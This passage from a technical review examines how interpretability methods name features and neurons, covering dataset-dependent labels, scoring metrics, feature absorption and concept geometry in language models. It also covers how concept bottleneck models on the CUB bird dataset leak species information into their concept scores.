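A class proxy could easily pass this review. Suppose a feature responds to ibises and its label is "curved beak". Every activating example shows a curved beak, random negatives rarely do, and all three language models may well agree on the label. An expert would reasonably call the feature well explained. For text, the category closest to a class proxy is missed context, where a description names certain words but the feature also depends on the topic. The experts' totals for this category ranged from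 243 to 731 features, but each was based on only two or three features that the expert had labelled by hand, so the totals are little more than guesses.

Comparing pairs of similar features was more revealing. One feature was active for words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not for "state", which activated a neighbouring feature. An expert noticed this exception only after putting the two features' examples side by side. The neighbour's examples served as hard negatives and took no extra work to collect. The same method should work for birds, since the top images of a tern feature are a good place to look for birds that resemble gulls.

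### Testing rival labels with new images

When a collection lacks the right negatives, a program can make them. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) names features with MAIA, an agent that designs and runs experiments on a feature before describing it. MAIA can generate or edit images to test, for example, whether a feature responds to a colour or a shape. For the gull feature, four images would be enough to separate the four labels. The table shows whether each label predicts activity.

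| Test image | "Gull" | "White head" | "Hooked bill" | "Sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown young gull in a car park | yes | no | yes | no |
| Laysan albatross at sea | no | yes | yes | yes |
| White dove over the sea | no | yes | no | yes |
| Empty sea | no | no | no | yes |

Each image needs several versions because the generator may change more than the agent requested, such as giving the brown gull a pale head. The agent also has to propose the right alternative explanations. If it never proposes "sea", it will probably not generate an image of an empty sea.

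Such experiments are impractical for a whole dictionary, so Stammer and colleagues first select the features that a task needs. They train an ordinary classifier as a teacher, then build a concept bottleneck by repeatedly adding the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference between the two models' outputs. This selected 34 features from a dictionary of 8,192 for Imagenette, a simple ten-class dataset, and 447 for skin lesions.

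The selection favours features that carry information about the class. For tasks with many classes, it can start with one class-specific feature for each. Stammer and colleagues argue that a coarse concept is not automatically a shortcut, because a task may only require a coarse distinction. That is a fair reason to use such a feature for classification, but the feature still needs an accurate name, such as "chain saw" for one that detects chain saws.

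One of Stammer and colleagues' own examples shows that the agent can misname a feature. It named an Imagenette feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activate the feature most strongly show handle-like parts that more plausibly belong to a chain saw. Stammer and colleagues think the confusion probably comes from the dataset's chain saw class. They describe the pattern as a mechanical fixture with a handle, which would make the agent's name too specific. The feature might instead respond to whole chain saws. Pictures of electric drills, which have a similar handle but are not one of the ten classes, would help show whether it responds to the handle or the whole saw. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name the agent proposes, and they leave verifying the names to future work.

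## How do the dataset and its label hierarchy shape the name a feature gets?

A labelling method can assign only names in its vocabulary and check them only against the pictures or texts in its dataset. Changing either can change a neuron's name even though the network stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens by explaining one network with two datasets.

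### One network, two sets of names

The network sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, such as bedroom or corn field. Ramaswamy and colleagues named its neurons using two datasets, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103), which both have labels for objects and their parts. They used Network Dissection, which compares the regions where a neuron is most active with the regions labelled for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's name if it scores above 0.04.

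With both datasets, 123 neurons passed this cutoff. The table shows five of them.

| Neuron | ADE20k label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | runway | 0.07 | airplane | 0.19 |
| 318 | computer | 0.08 | TV | 0.25 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.07 | horse | 0.17 |
| 257 | tent | 0.04 | bus | 0.28 |
| 384 | washer | 0.04 | bicycle | 0.20 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two as similar and the other three as very different. In the full list in the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 69 of the 123 neurons have very different labels (the main text gives 60). Some of these are debatable, such as two neurons labeled "car" with one dataset and "bus" with the other, but most are not.

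Perhaps neuron 257 responds to both tents and buses. In the supplement's test of this idea, only 7 of the 69 neurons score above 0.04 for both of their labels. I don't think this rules the idea out, because the test depends on the same vocabularies. All nine neurons in the list whose label became "bus" with Pascal score zero for "bus" on ADE20k, probably because ADE20k calls a bus an "autobus".

Concept activation vectors also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts, probes trained on each dataset predicted the concept well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, compared with about 0.04 typically for random directions in a layer of 512 neurons. The choice of probe may explain part of this. Pahde and colleagues showed that a classifier's weights also depend on what else varies in the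 data, so two good probes can point in different directions. Comparing vectors from two halves of one dataset would show how much of the difference comes from changing datasets.

Explanations of whole classes varied just as much with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the network's answer from the concept labels. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

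### How a dataset favours some names

Part of the reason is that the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Suppose a neuron responds equally to all four-legged animals. In a dataset where horses make up 60% of the animal area, cows 30% and sheep 10%, the label "horse" has the highest IoU of the three, 0.6, so the neuron gets that name. If cows make up 60% of the animal area in another dataset, the same neuron gets the name "cow". The label "four-legged animal" would have an IoU of 1 in both datasets, but the neuron can't get that name if the vocabulary doesn't include it.

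Rare concepts are at a further disadvantage. Suppose the method counts a neuron as active on the 0.5% of image positions where it responds most strongly, and a concept covers only 0.01% of positions. Even if the neuron responds to every instance of that concept more strongly than to anything else, the IoU is at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The method therefore gives the neuron another concept's name or no name at all, even though it detects the rare concept perfectly.

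A language model that writes its own labels has no fixed vocabulary, but it still tends to use some descriptions more than others. Kim and colleagues, who built DECODE, note that different language models often give contradictory explanations of the same feature.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a naming dataset that resembles the network's training data. In the supplement, they retrained the scene classifier's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on each dataset. The retrained classifier matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which they treat as upper limits on how much of the network each dataset can explain. Choosing a similar dataset is sensible for describing what a network does on ordinary inputs, but such a dataset also repeats the training data's correlations, so it does little to expose class proxies.

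### Does the network see the concept before the class?

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet and then infers the room. The naming results weaken this claim because they leave it unclear which concept the network detected. If neuron 257 detected tents in order to recognise a campsite, changing the dataset should not have changed the neuron's name to "bus".

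Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested more directly whether the concepts are at least as easy to learn as the classes they explain. They trained linear probes for the concepts on activations from an ImageNet classifier and measured average precision, adjusted as if every concept were as rare as a single class. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For CUB, the median was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

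The adjustment makes these figures look worse than one might expect. Suppose a detector finds 90% of toilets and raises a false alarm on 5% of other pictures. If one picture in ten shows a toilet, 67% of its alarms are correct, but if one in 365 does, only about 5% of them are correct.

For each of ten scene classes, at least one of the five concepts that mattered most in the class's explanation was harder to learn than the class itself. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while toilet scored 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%.

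This makes it unlikely that the network first identifies each of these objects reliably and then infers the room from them. It may instead recognise the bathroom from its general appearance, and the "screen door" score may follow from that. But the result doesn't rule out the first step being unreliable and still useful, because several weak clues can add up to a reliable answer. If five independent clues each point to the right class 75% of the time, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation, which seems too strong to me.

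The comparison also favours the classes. The scene classifier's layers could all adapt to the scenes, whereas each concept got only a linear probe on frozen activations, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. Probing the scene classifier's activations instead made no significant difference, but the probes still had no more examples to learn from.

Even with the right concepts, an explanation can be too long to use. In a study with 125 participants, people found 72% of the concepts present in a picture when they had a list of 8 to check, and 57% when the list had 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore suggest using fewer than 32.

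### Dog or terrier?

Names also differ in how general they are. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes of equal size, 100 of which are dog breeds. One feature is active for every picture of 20 terrier breeds and for nothing else. Given the pictures that activate this feature most strongly, a labelling program outputs the name "dog".

The program then tests this label on active pictures and an equal number of random inactive ones. All the active pictures show dogs. Of the 980 inactive classes, 900 are not dogs, so the label is right about 900/980 = 92% of the inactive pictures. The balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

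$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{900}{980}\right) \approx 0.96.$$

If the inactive pictures all show other dogs, the label fits every picture in the test, so its balanced accuracy drops to 0.5. A dog detector based on this feature would miss four out of five dogs.

The next table compares "dog" with the correct label and with one that is too narrow, "wire-haired terrier", which here covers ten of the 20 breeds. Each score is calculated over all 1,000 classes.

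| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that are active | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Wire-haired terrier | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The first column cannot distinguish "dog" from "terrier", and the second cannot distinguish "terrier" from "wire-haired terrier". Accuracy is high for all three because most pictures show no dog and do not activate the feature.

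### Two sanity checks for scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such scores. They took neurons whose correct concept they knew or had a good label for, and damaged the concept labels in two ways. The missing labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random other inputs, which imitates a name that is too broad. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones.

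The table gives the share of real neurons for which each score fell. Recall here is the share of active inputs that fit the label, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that are active.

| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
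| AUC | 95% | 59% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | no |
| Correlation, half the sample from the strongest inputs | 88% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | yes |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a perfect label fits a share $c$ of the inputs, doubling it lowers the balanced accuracy from 1 to

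$$1 - \frac{c}{2(1-c)}.$$

For a concept that appears in one in a thousand inputs, this is 0.9995, even though half of the positive labels are now wrong. The IoU falls to 0.5 however rare the concept is. Dictionary features are usually rare by design, so this difference matters a great deal for them.

Correlation fails when half of the sample comes from the strongest inputs. Much of the earlier work on automatic labels, including the GPT-2 XL labels, took its scores from such samples. Asking whether a person would apply the label to the top images also measures recall, so it cannot detect a name that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues found the opposite bias in tests that generate new images from a label. These tests favour narrow names because nobody knows which of the other images also fit the label.

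Doubling labels at random crudely imitates calling a terrier feature "dog", but using real broader categories gave essentially the same results. Oikarinen and colleagues then tested how well each score picks out the correct name for neurons with a known function, such as a classifier's output neurons. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, and the area under the precision-recall curve 0.84. They recommend these three overall but warn that cosine similarity is sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

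A better metric still depends on the dataset. The IoU of "dog" in the terrier example is 0.2 because terriers make up a fifth of the dogs. In pictures from a terrier show, where they might make up 90%, the same wrong label would get 0.9. A better metric also doesn't help if the concept labels were copied from the classes.

### When a general feature goes silent

A broad name is sometimes wrong because of the dictionary itself. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers.

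The sparsity penalty favors a dictionary whose "dog" feature stays silent on terriers. Suppose a picture of a terrier produces the activation $u + v$, where $u$ stands for "dog", $v$ stands for "terrier", and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary with separate "dog" and "terrier" features needs two entries of size 1, so the penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ is $2\lambda$. If the terrier feature points along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, a single entry of size $\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same activation, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$.

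*A is for Absorption* shows absorption in a small simulation with four known features, one of which occurs only with another. After training, the entry for the general feature responded only when the specific feature was absent, and the specific entry's direction contained both features. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

In real dictionaries, the exceptions can look arbitrary. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95% of them and inactive on the rest. A labelling program is given only words that activate the feature, so "starts with S" looks right. The feature's IoU could also be 0.95, high enough that few people would investigate. One can find such gaps by starting from the concept and looking for cases that the main feature misses but other features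 cover. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a feature misses three of ten cases in this way, so its absorption score is 30%.

Absorption is different from feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, each of which can have an accurate name. After absorption, the general feature keeps a name that is wrong for some cases.

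Absorption also makes it harder to tell concept detectors from class proxies. It happens when one concept implies another, as being a zebra practically implies having stripes. A "striped" feature might fail to activate on zebras because the zebra feature already includes the stripes. The "striped" feature's activity would then differ between species that show stripes equally often, which would look like evidence that it follows the class. The zebra feature might also be named "striped".

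### Do language models arrange categories geometrically?

If "dog" and "terrier" had a known geometric relation inside a model, we could perhaps tell how general a feature is without a naming dataset. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that such a relation exists. They study the unembedding vectors, which a language model uses to turn its final activations into a probability for each word. They first whiten these vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction.

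Moving the activations along an "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. Park and colleagues prove that if vectors with this property exist, then

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The direction that separates mammals from other animals is perpendicular to the direction that represents animals. Categories such as mammal, bird and fish should also form the corners of a simplex. These predictions fit Gemma 2B well in a test with 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific.

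In December 2024, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reported the same geometry in cases where it should not appear. The directions for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random words also formed simplices, as did animal categories in an untrained unembedding.

A made-up category can pass the test exactly. Suppose whitening makes the vectors for "spoon", "cloud" and "Tuesday" perpendicular, each with length one, and we call them a category with the average vector $m$. Then $m \cdot \text{spoon}$ and $m \cdot m$ both equal $1/3$, so $m \cdot (\text{spoon} - m) = 0$. Real vocabularies have more words than dimensions, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular, but in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions the cosine between two random vectors is typically only about 0.02.

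This is the same problem as with random groupings of classes, and I think it means the perpendicular vectors and simplices can't count as evidence. Another of Park and colleagues' tests avoids the problem and shows that words in a real category do have something in common. They fitted each category's vector on some of its words and tested it on the others. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0, and this pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembeddings. In the made-up category, a vector fitted on "spoon" and "cloud" would give "Tuesday" a score of 0.

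The same caution applies to simplices elsewhere. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds that three languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, but almost any three or four points would do the same. The paper also finds that the distances reflect how similar the languages are, which is more informative. Training can also produce simplices without any hierarchy, as happens with neural collapse in classifiers. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), later theory extends neural collapse to language models by treating next-word prediction as a kind of classification.

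In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) find that the hierarchy is real but explain it by how often words appear near each other. "Tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism", and in their example the association falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step in WordNet. They prove that under this kind of decay, the main directions of variation among word vectors first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. Gemma 2B and word2vec, a much simpler method, both matched this prediction better than shuffled words did. Vectors built only from the fitted decay also reproduced the nearly perpendicular relation, so the geometry is not evidence of a special mechanism for categories.

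*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (November 2026) reports the most recent negative result. It applied Park and colleagues' estimator to mathematical concepts, using activations from texts about each one. The cosine that should be 0 was −0.67 to −0.68 for a true parent and −0.70 for a random unrelated concept. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length give −0.71, so the parents were barely closer to their children than unrelated concepts were. The WordNet results may differ because a parent's vector there is fitted on many of the same words as its child's.

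Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent support in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They learned linear maps from the activations for an item, such as Tokyo, to those for its parent, Japan. For places, they trained the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Across four models and five subject areas, the maps identified the correct parent 74 to 84% of the time, compared with at most 1.8% when the researchers shuffled the parents within each level. The earlier objection does not apply because a made-up category has no relation that could carry over to a new continent.

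Sakata and colleagues also used the resulting vectors to change a place's country inside the model. When they moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model's answers for its region and continent changed to Northern Africa and Africa. But in Llama 3.1 8B, when the new country was on another continent, it outscored the old country in only 30% of cases, while the new continent outscored the old one in 63%. A vector named "part of Morocco" may therefore shift the model's answers toward Africa more reliably than toward Morocco.

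## Do concept bottleneck models see the concept or recognise the class?

In a concept bottleneck model, the name "curved beak" comes from labels people gave to photographs, so nobody has to guess it after training. Whether the model's "curved beak" score responds to the beak depends on what those labels record and how the designers train the model.

### Three ways to train the two halves

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train $g$, which scores the concepts, and $f$, which names the species from the scores:

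- Independent: $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from photographs, and $f$ learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. Once training is over, $f$ gets the scores from $g$ in place of the labels.
- Sequential: $g$ learns first, in the same way. The designers then freeze it and train $f$ on its scores.
- Joint: both halves learn together by minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$.

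The first two schemes produce the same concept scores, as Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *SUB*, a benchmark of generated bird pictures. Joint training can change the scores, because the class loss also trains $g$ to produce any scores that help $f$ predict the species. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more concept accuracy the model can lose in exchange for better species prediction.

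A score between 0 and 1 can contain information about the class that the true concept label does not, which is called leakage. Suppose herring gulls and ring-billed gulls are both labelled as having a white head. If $g$ outputs 0.95 for herring gulls and 0.85 for ring-billed gulls, both scores round to "yes" and the concept accuracy is perfect, but $f$ can use the difference to tell the two species apart. Independent training prevents $f$ from learning to do this because $f$ trains only on zeros and ones.

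Saralajew and colleagues, who audited bottleneck models on CUB in October 2026, distinguish two failures. In the first, the species prediction uses information missing from the scores a person can inspect. Concept embedding models can fail this way because they pass $f$ a vector for each concept, often 16 numbers long, but show the user only a single score. In the second, $f$ uses only the scores, but the scores themselves follow the species. Independent training does not prevent this, because training $g$ on the concept labels alone can still teach it to recognise species.

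### What a species lookup can score

A model that always recognises the species can look up all 112 of CUB's class-level concept labels and reach 100% concept accuracy, even on photographs that show only the bird's head. The lookup table has 200 rows, one per species, and every row is different.

A lookup also scores well when it sometimes gets the species wrong. If it identifies a share $a$ of the birds correctly, and the wrong species shares a fraction $s$ of its labels with the right one, then

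$$\text{concept accuracy} = a + (1-a)\,s.$$

Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint model that named 72.6% of the species correctly and predicted 94.8% of the class-level labels. A model that only predicted the species and looked up its labels would get 94.5% of them right at the same species accuracy, if wrongly predicted species shared on average a fraction $s = 0.8$ of their labels with the true species. That value is plausible because most attributes are absent from most species and a model usually confuses birds that look alike. So a concept accuracy of about 95% is no evidence that the model does anything beyond recognising species.

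Researchers still use these labels. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes the class-level version of CUB as "denoised", and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same 112 labels. The 2026 paper also uses Animals with Attributes 2, which gives each of 50 kinds of animal one fixed list of 85 attributes, so a model could predict those attributes too by recognising the animal and looking up its list.

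### Early evidence of leakage and misplaced scores

Researchers noticed both failures soon after the first bottleneck models appeared. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), credit two studies from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues found that jointly trained concept scores contained information beyond the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues extended this finding to any model with continuous scores, and also found some leakage, though less, when the scores were only zeros and ones.

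Heidemann and colleagues asked whether a model can learn a concept that usually occurs with another. When they removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, the model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It remained highly confident in two of these three predictions after they removed the whole head.

They then trained the model on generated pictures of solid shapes in which cubes and rings always appeared together, and tested it on pictures in which the two varied separately. The model detected rings with 100% accuracy and cubes with 44%, which is no better than guessing. It had evidently learned to recognise the ring and used it to predict both shapes. For another pair, accuracy on the weaker shape fell only at correlations of about 0.9 or higher when the model was trained on the full training set, but it fell at lower correlations when there were fewer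 pictures.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered parts of the picture and measured how far each concept score moved. For an ordinary bottleneck model, they got these average changes on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pictures | Covering the concept's own region | Covering another concept's region |
|---|---|---|
| Generated shapes that vary independently | 0.500 | 0.052 |
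| Everyday scenes (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.113 | 0.107 |

The first row suggests that such a model can learn to use the right region when no other region predicts the concept. On CUB, covering the tail had almost the same effect on the tail-colour score as covering a different part. Three newer kinds of bottleneck model, including a concept embedding model, also showed almost no difference on CUB. Training on class-level labels encourages this, because a bird whose tail is out of sight keeps its tail label, so a score that stays the same when the tail is hidden counts as correct.

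### How often do the labels match the photograph?

CUB also has the original image-level labels, so Saralajew and colleagues could measure how often the two kinds of label agree. Across all photographs and all 112 attributes, the labels matched for about 82% of the photograph-attribute pairs. Annotators had rated their certainty from 1 to 4. Keeping only the labels with the highest certainty discarded nearly half of the pairs but raised agreement only to about 84%, so annotators' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch.

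In roughly 65% of the disagreements, the annotator saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent, which happens when the attribute is visible in only a minority of the species' photographs. In the other 35%, the label marks an attribute as present but the annotator did not see it, perhaps because the bird was facing the wrong way.

In *SUB*, Bader and colleagues report a much lower agreement, 57.5%, because they count only 17 of the 112 attributes, and only where the class-level labels mark them as present. Most attributes are absent from most birds, and agreement about absent attributes raises the average. When they count present and absent attributes together elsewhere in the paper, agreement is 79.4% for the attributes in their benchmark and 82.5% for all 112, which matches the audit.

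Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can get well above 82% on class-level labels only by predicting what is typical of the species. This is slightly too strong, because annotators also make mistakes, and a perfect detector would not repeat them. If annotators get one label in ten wrong at random, and correct image-level labels agree with the class-level ones on a share $t$ of pairs, the observed agreement is $0.9t + 0.1(1-t)$, which equals 82% when $t$ is 90%. The models' 95% would still be suspicious compared with 90%, but less so than compared with 82%.

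Training on image-level labels does not obviously solve the problem. If you know only a photograph's species, the best guess is the majority label for that species, so 82% is also roughly the class-lookup baseline for image-level labels. The two standard models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on image-level labels got only 80% of them right, while models trained on class-level labels got 81% of them right.

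### How much do the true concepts reveal about the species?

If a bottleneck model's scores contained information only about the named concepts, its species accuracy could not be much higher than those concepts allow. To estimate that level, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the species from the annotators' image-level labels, without the photographs. A neural network reached 37.5% accuracy, higher than a linear classifier or an ensemble of decision trees. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the labels are informative, but bottleneck models on CUB often reach 70% or more.

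Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a range rather than a limit, because the image-level labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label discards detail that a score could legitimately keep, such as how strongly a beak curves. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species, so more data might have helped, but a gap of over 30 points still needs an explanation.

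The same test would not work with class-level labels. Each species has its own combination of labels, so a classifier could name every species perfectly by looking up which species has that combination.

### Three gaps between a model and its scores

To see where the extra accuracy comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to name the species from different parts of a finished model. They tested a joint bottleneck model (CBM below) and a concept embedding model (CEM). One probe got the concept scores, a second got the scores rounded to yes or no, and for the CEM a third got the hidden vectors. They defined three gaps:

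$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{model}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{scores}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{encoding}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{scores}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{rounded}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{embedding}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{vectors}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{scores}}$$

The table gives species accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points, which come from the unrounded figures.

| Labels and model | Model itself | Scores | Rounded | Vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
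|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level, CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Class-level, CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Image-level, CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 16.3 |
| Image-level, CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |

The CEM's species predictions depend partly on information the user cannot see. With image-level labels, its scores predict species with 52% accuracy, while the full model reaches 67.5%. The probe on the vectors recovers the whole difference, so linear probes are unlikely to be too weak for the task.

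The CBM's bypass gap is harder to interpret because a plain bottleneck model predicts the species from the scores, so there should be nothing to bypass. Saralajew and colleagues note that some or all of the gap may arise because the model's own $f$ was trained together with $g$, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores.

With class-level labels, the encoding gap is close to zero, but the rounded scores still identify 69% of the species. This is because 112 yes-or-no answers are enough to show which species the model has recognised. A small gap therefore does not rule out leakage, and rounding does not remove it here, although researchers often recommend rounding as a cure.

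Saralajew and colleagues tested this by comparing the CEM's rounded scores with each species' row in the lookup table. The scores differed from the closest row in an average of only 3.9 of 112 places, and that row belonged to the correct species for 70.5% of the photographs. Annotators' labels for the same photographs differ from the row for the bird's own species in about 20 places on average, so the CEM's scores are much closer to a standard species description than people's labels are.

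Rounding is more useful for the CEM with image-level labels. It lowers the accuracy of the CEM's scores from 52.2% to 38.8%, about the level the annotators' labels support. The CBM's rounded scores still give 52.1% accuracy.

### Where the class information comes from

Saralajew and colleagues then looked for the design choices that let species information into the scores. They examined four:

- How much of the picture each feature depends on. A standard network combines evidence from the whole photograph, so a score for wing colour can use the head or the background.
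- Whether the concepts share features. Standard models compute all 112 scores from the same vector, and one strong pattern can raise many scores together.
- Whether the length of that vector affects the scores. A standard score is $s_i = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert \cos\theta_i$, where $h$ is the feature vector, $w_i$ is the weight vector for concept $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. A longer $h$ strengthens every score without pointing any more closely towards the concept.
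- Whether the class loss also trains the concept scores, as it does in joint training.

They varied the first choice by using BagNets, networks that compute each feature from a small square patch of the image. They tried patches 33, 17 and 9 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide. Each concept score was the strongest response from any patch. They measured class information by training a linear probe to predict the species from the frozen scores. All the models in the next table were trained on class-level labels.

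| Features from | Features shared? | Class loss used? | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture (ResNet50) | no | no | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33-pixel patches | no | no | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17-pixel patches | no | no | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9-pixel patches | no | no | 76.2% | 16% |
| 33-pixel patches | no | yes | 70.6% | 55% |
| Whole picture (ResNet50) | yes | no | 82.5% | 65% |
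| 33-pixel patches | yes | no | 77.2% | 21% |

Patch size matters most. Going from the whole picture to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Concept accuracy falls further with smaller patches, presumably because a 9-pixel square is too small to show a beak's shape or a wing's pattern.

Joint training has the opposite effect, raising species accuracy by 12 points and lowering concept accuracy by 20, so the scores become better evidence of the species but worse evidence of the concepts. Sharing features lowered both accuracies in these tests rather than adding class information. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the drop to their template, which compares each feature with a concept by angle alone.

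Every model in the table uses that comparison, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of vector length. A separate test on a standard bottleneck model isolated it. The lengths of the two vectors explained 99.7% of the variation in that model's scores. Fixing both lengths lowered concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but lowered species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

Saralajew and colleagues point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotators' labels support. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because species accuracy falls from 72% to 16% as the patch shrinks and so has to pass 37.5% somewhere. The same 33-pixel model reaches only 25% when it learns from image-level labels, the kind that produced the 37.5%. Its concept accuracy on class-level labels is 90%, above the 82% agreement, so it probably still uses some cues to the species.

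They did not test every combination of the four choices, and replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet may change more than the patch size. They therefore present the results as evidence of how class information gets in, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributes to a model's accuracy. All the results come from one dataset.

### Does a wing score depend on the wing?

With 33-pixel patches, one can find the exact patch that produced a score. CUB also records where 15 body parts are in each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often the patch behind a concept score lay within about 34 pixels of the right part. They used only cases where the attribute was present, the part was visible and the model had predicted the concept. These are the shares for the same model after training on each kind of label:

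| Part | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Under class-level labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts come mostly from the bird's head. The head is often the best guide to the species, and the species determines all 112 class-level labels, so the head predicts the wing label well even when the wing is hidden. Image-level labels weaken this shortcut because an annotator's answer about the wing can differ between photographs of the same species. The head's success rate was 4.4 times the body's under class-level labels and 1.3 times under image-level labels.

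The improvement does not extend to every part. With either kind of label, the tail and leg scores are no better than chance, or barely better. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the picture, so a random point would fall near the right part up to 7% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues also ran a stricter test on pairs of concepts that share a description, such as the same colour on two different parts. The patch was closer to the right part than to the other one in 52% of cases with class-level labels and 57% with image-level labels, where chance is 50%.

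They could not trace a CEM's scores to patches, so they blurred parts of the bird and measured how much the scores fell. Both models in this test had learned from class-level labels.

| Model | Right part blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Random area blurred | Species prediction changed after blurring the right part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33-pixel patches (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% |
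| CEM (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% |
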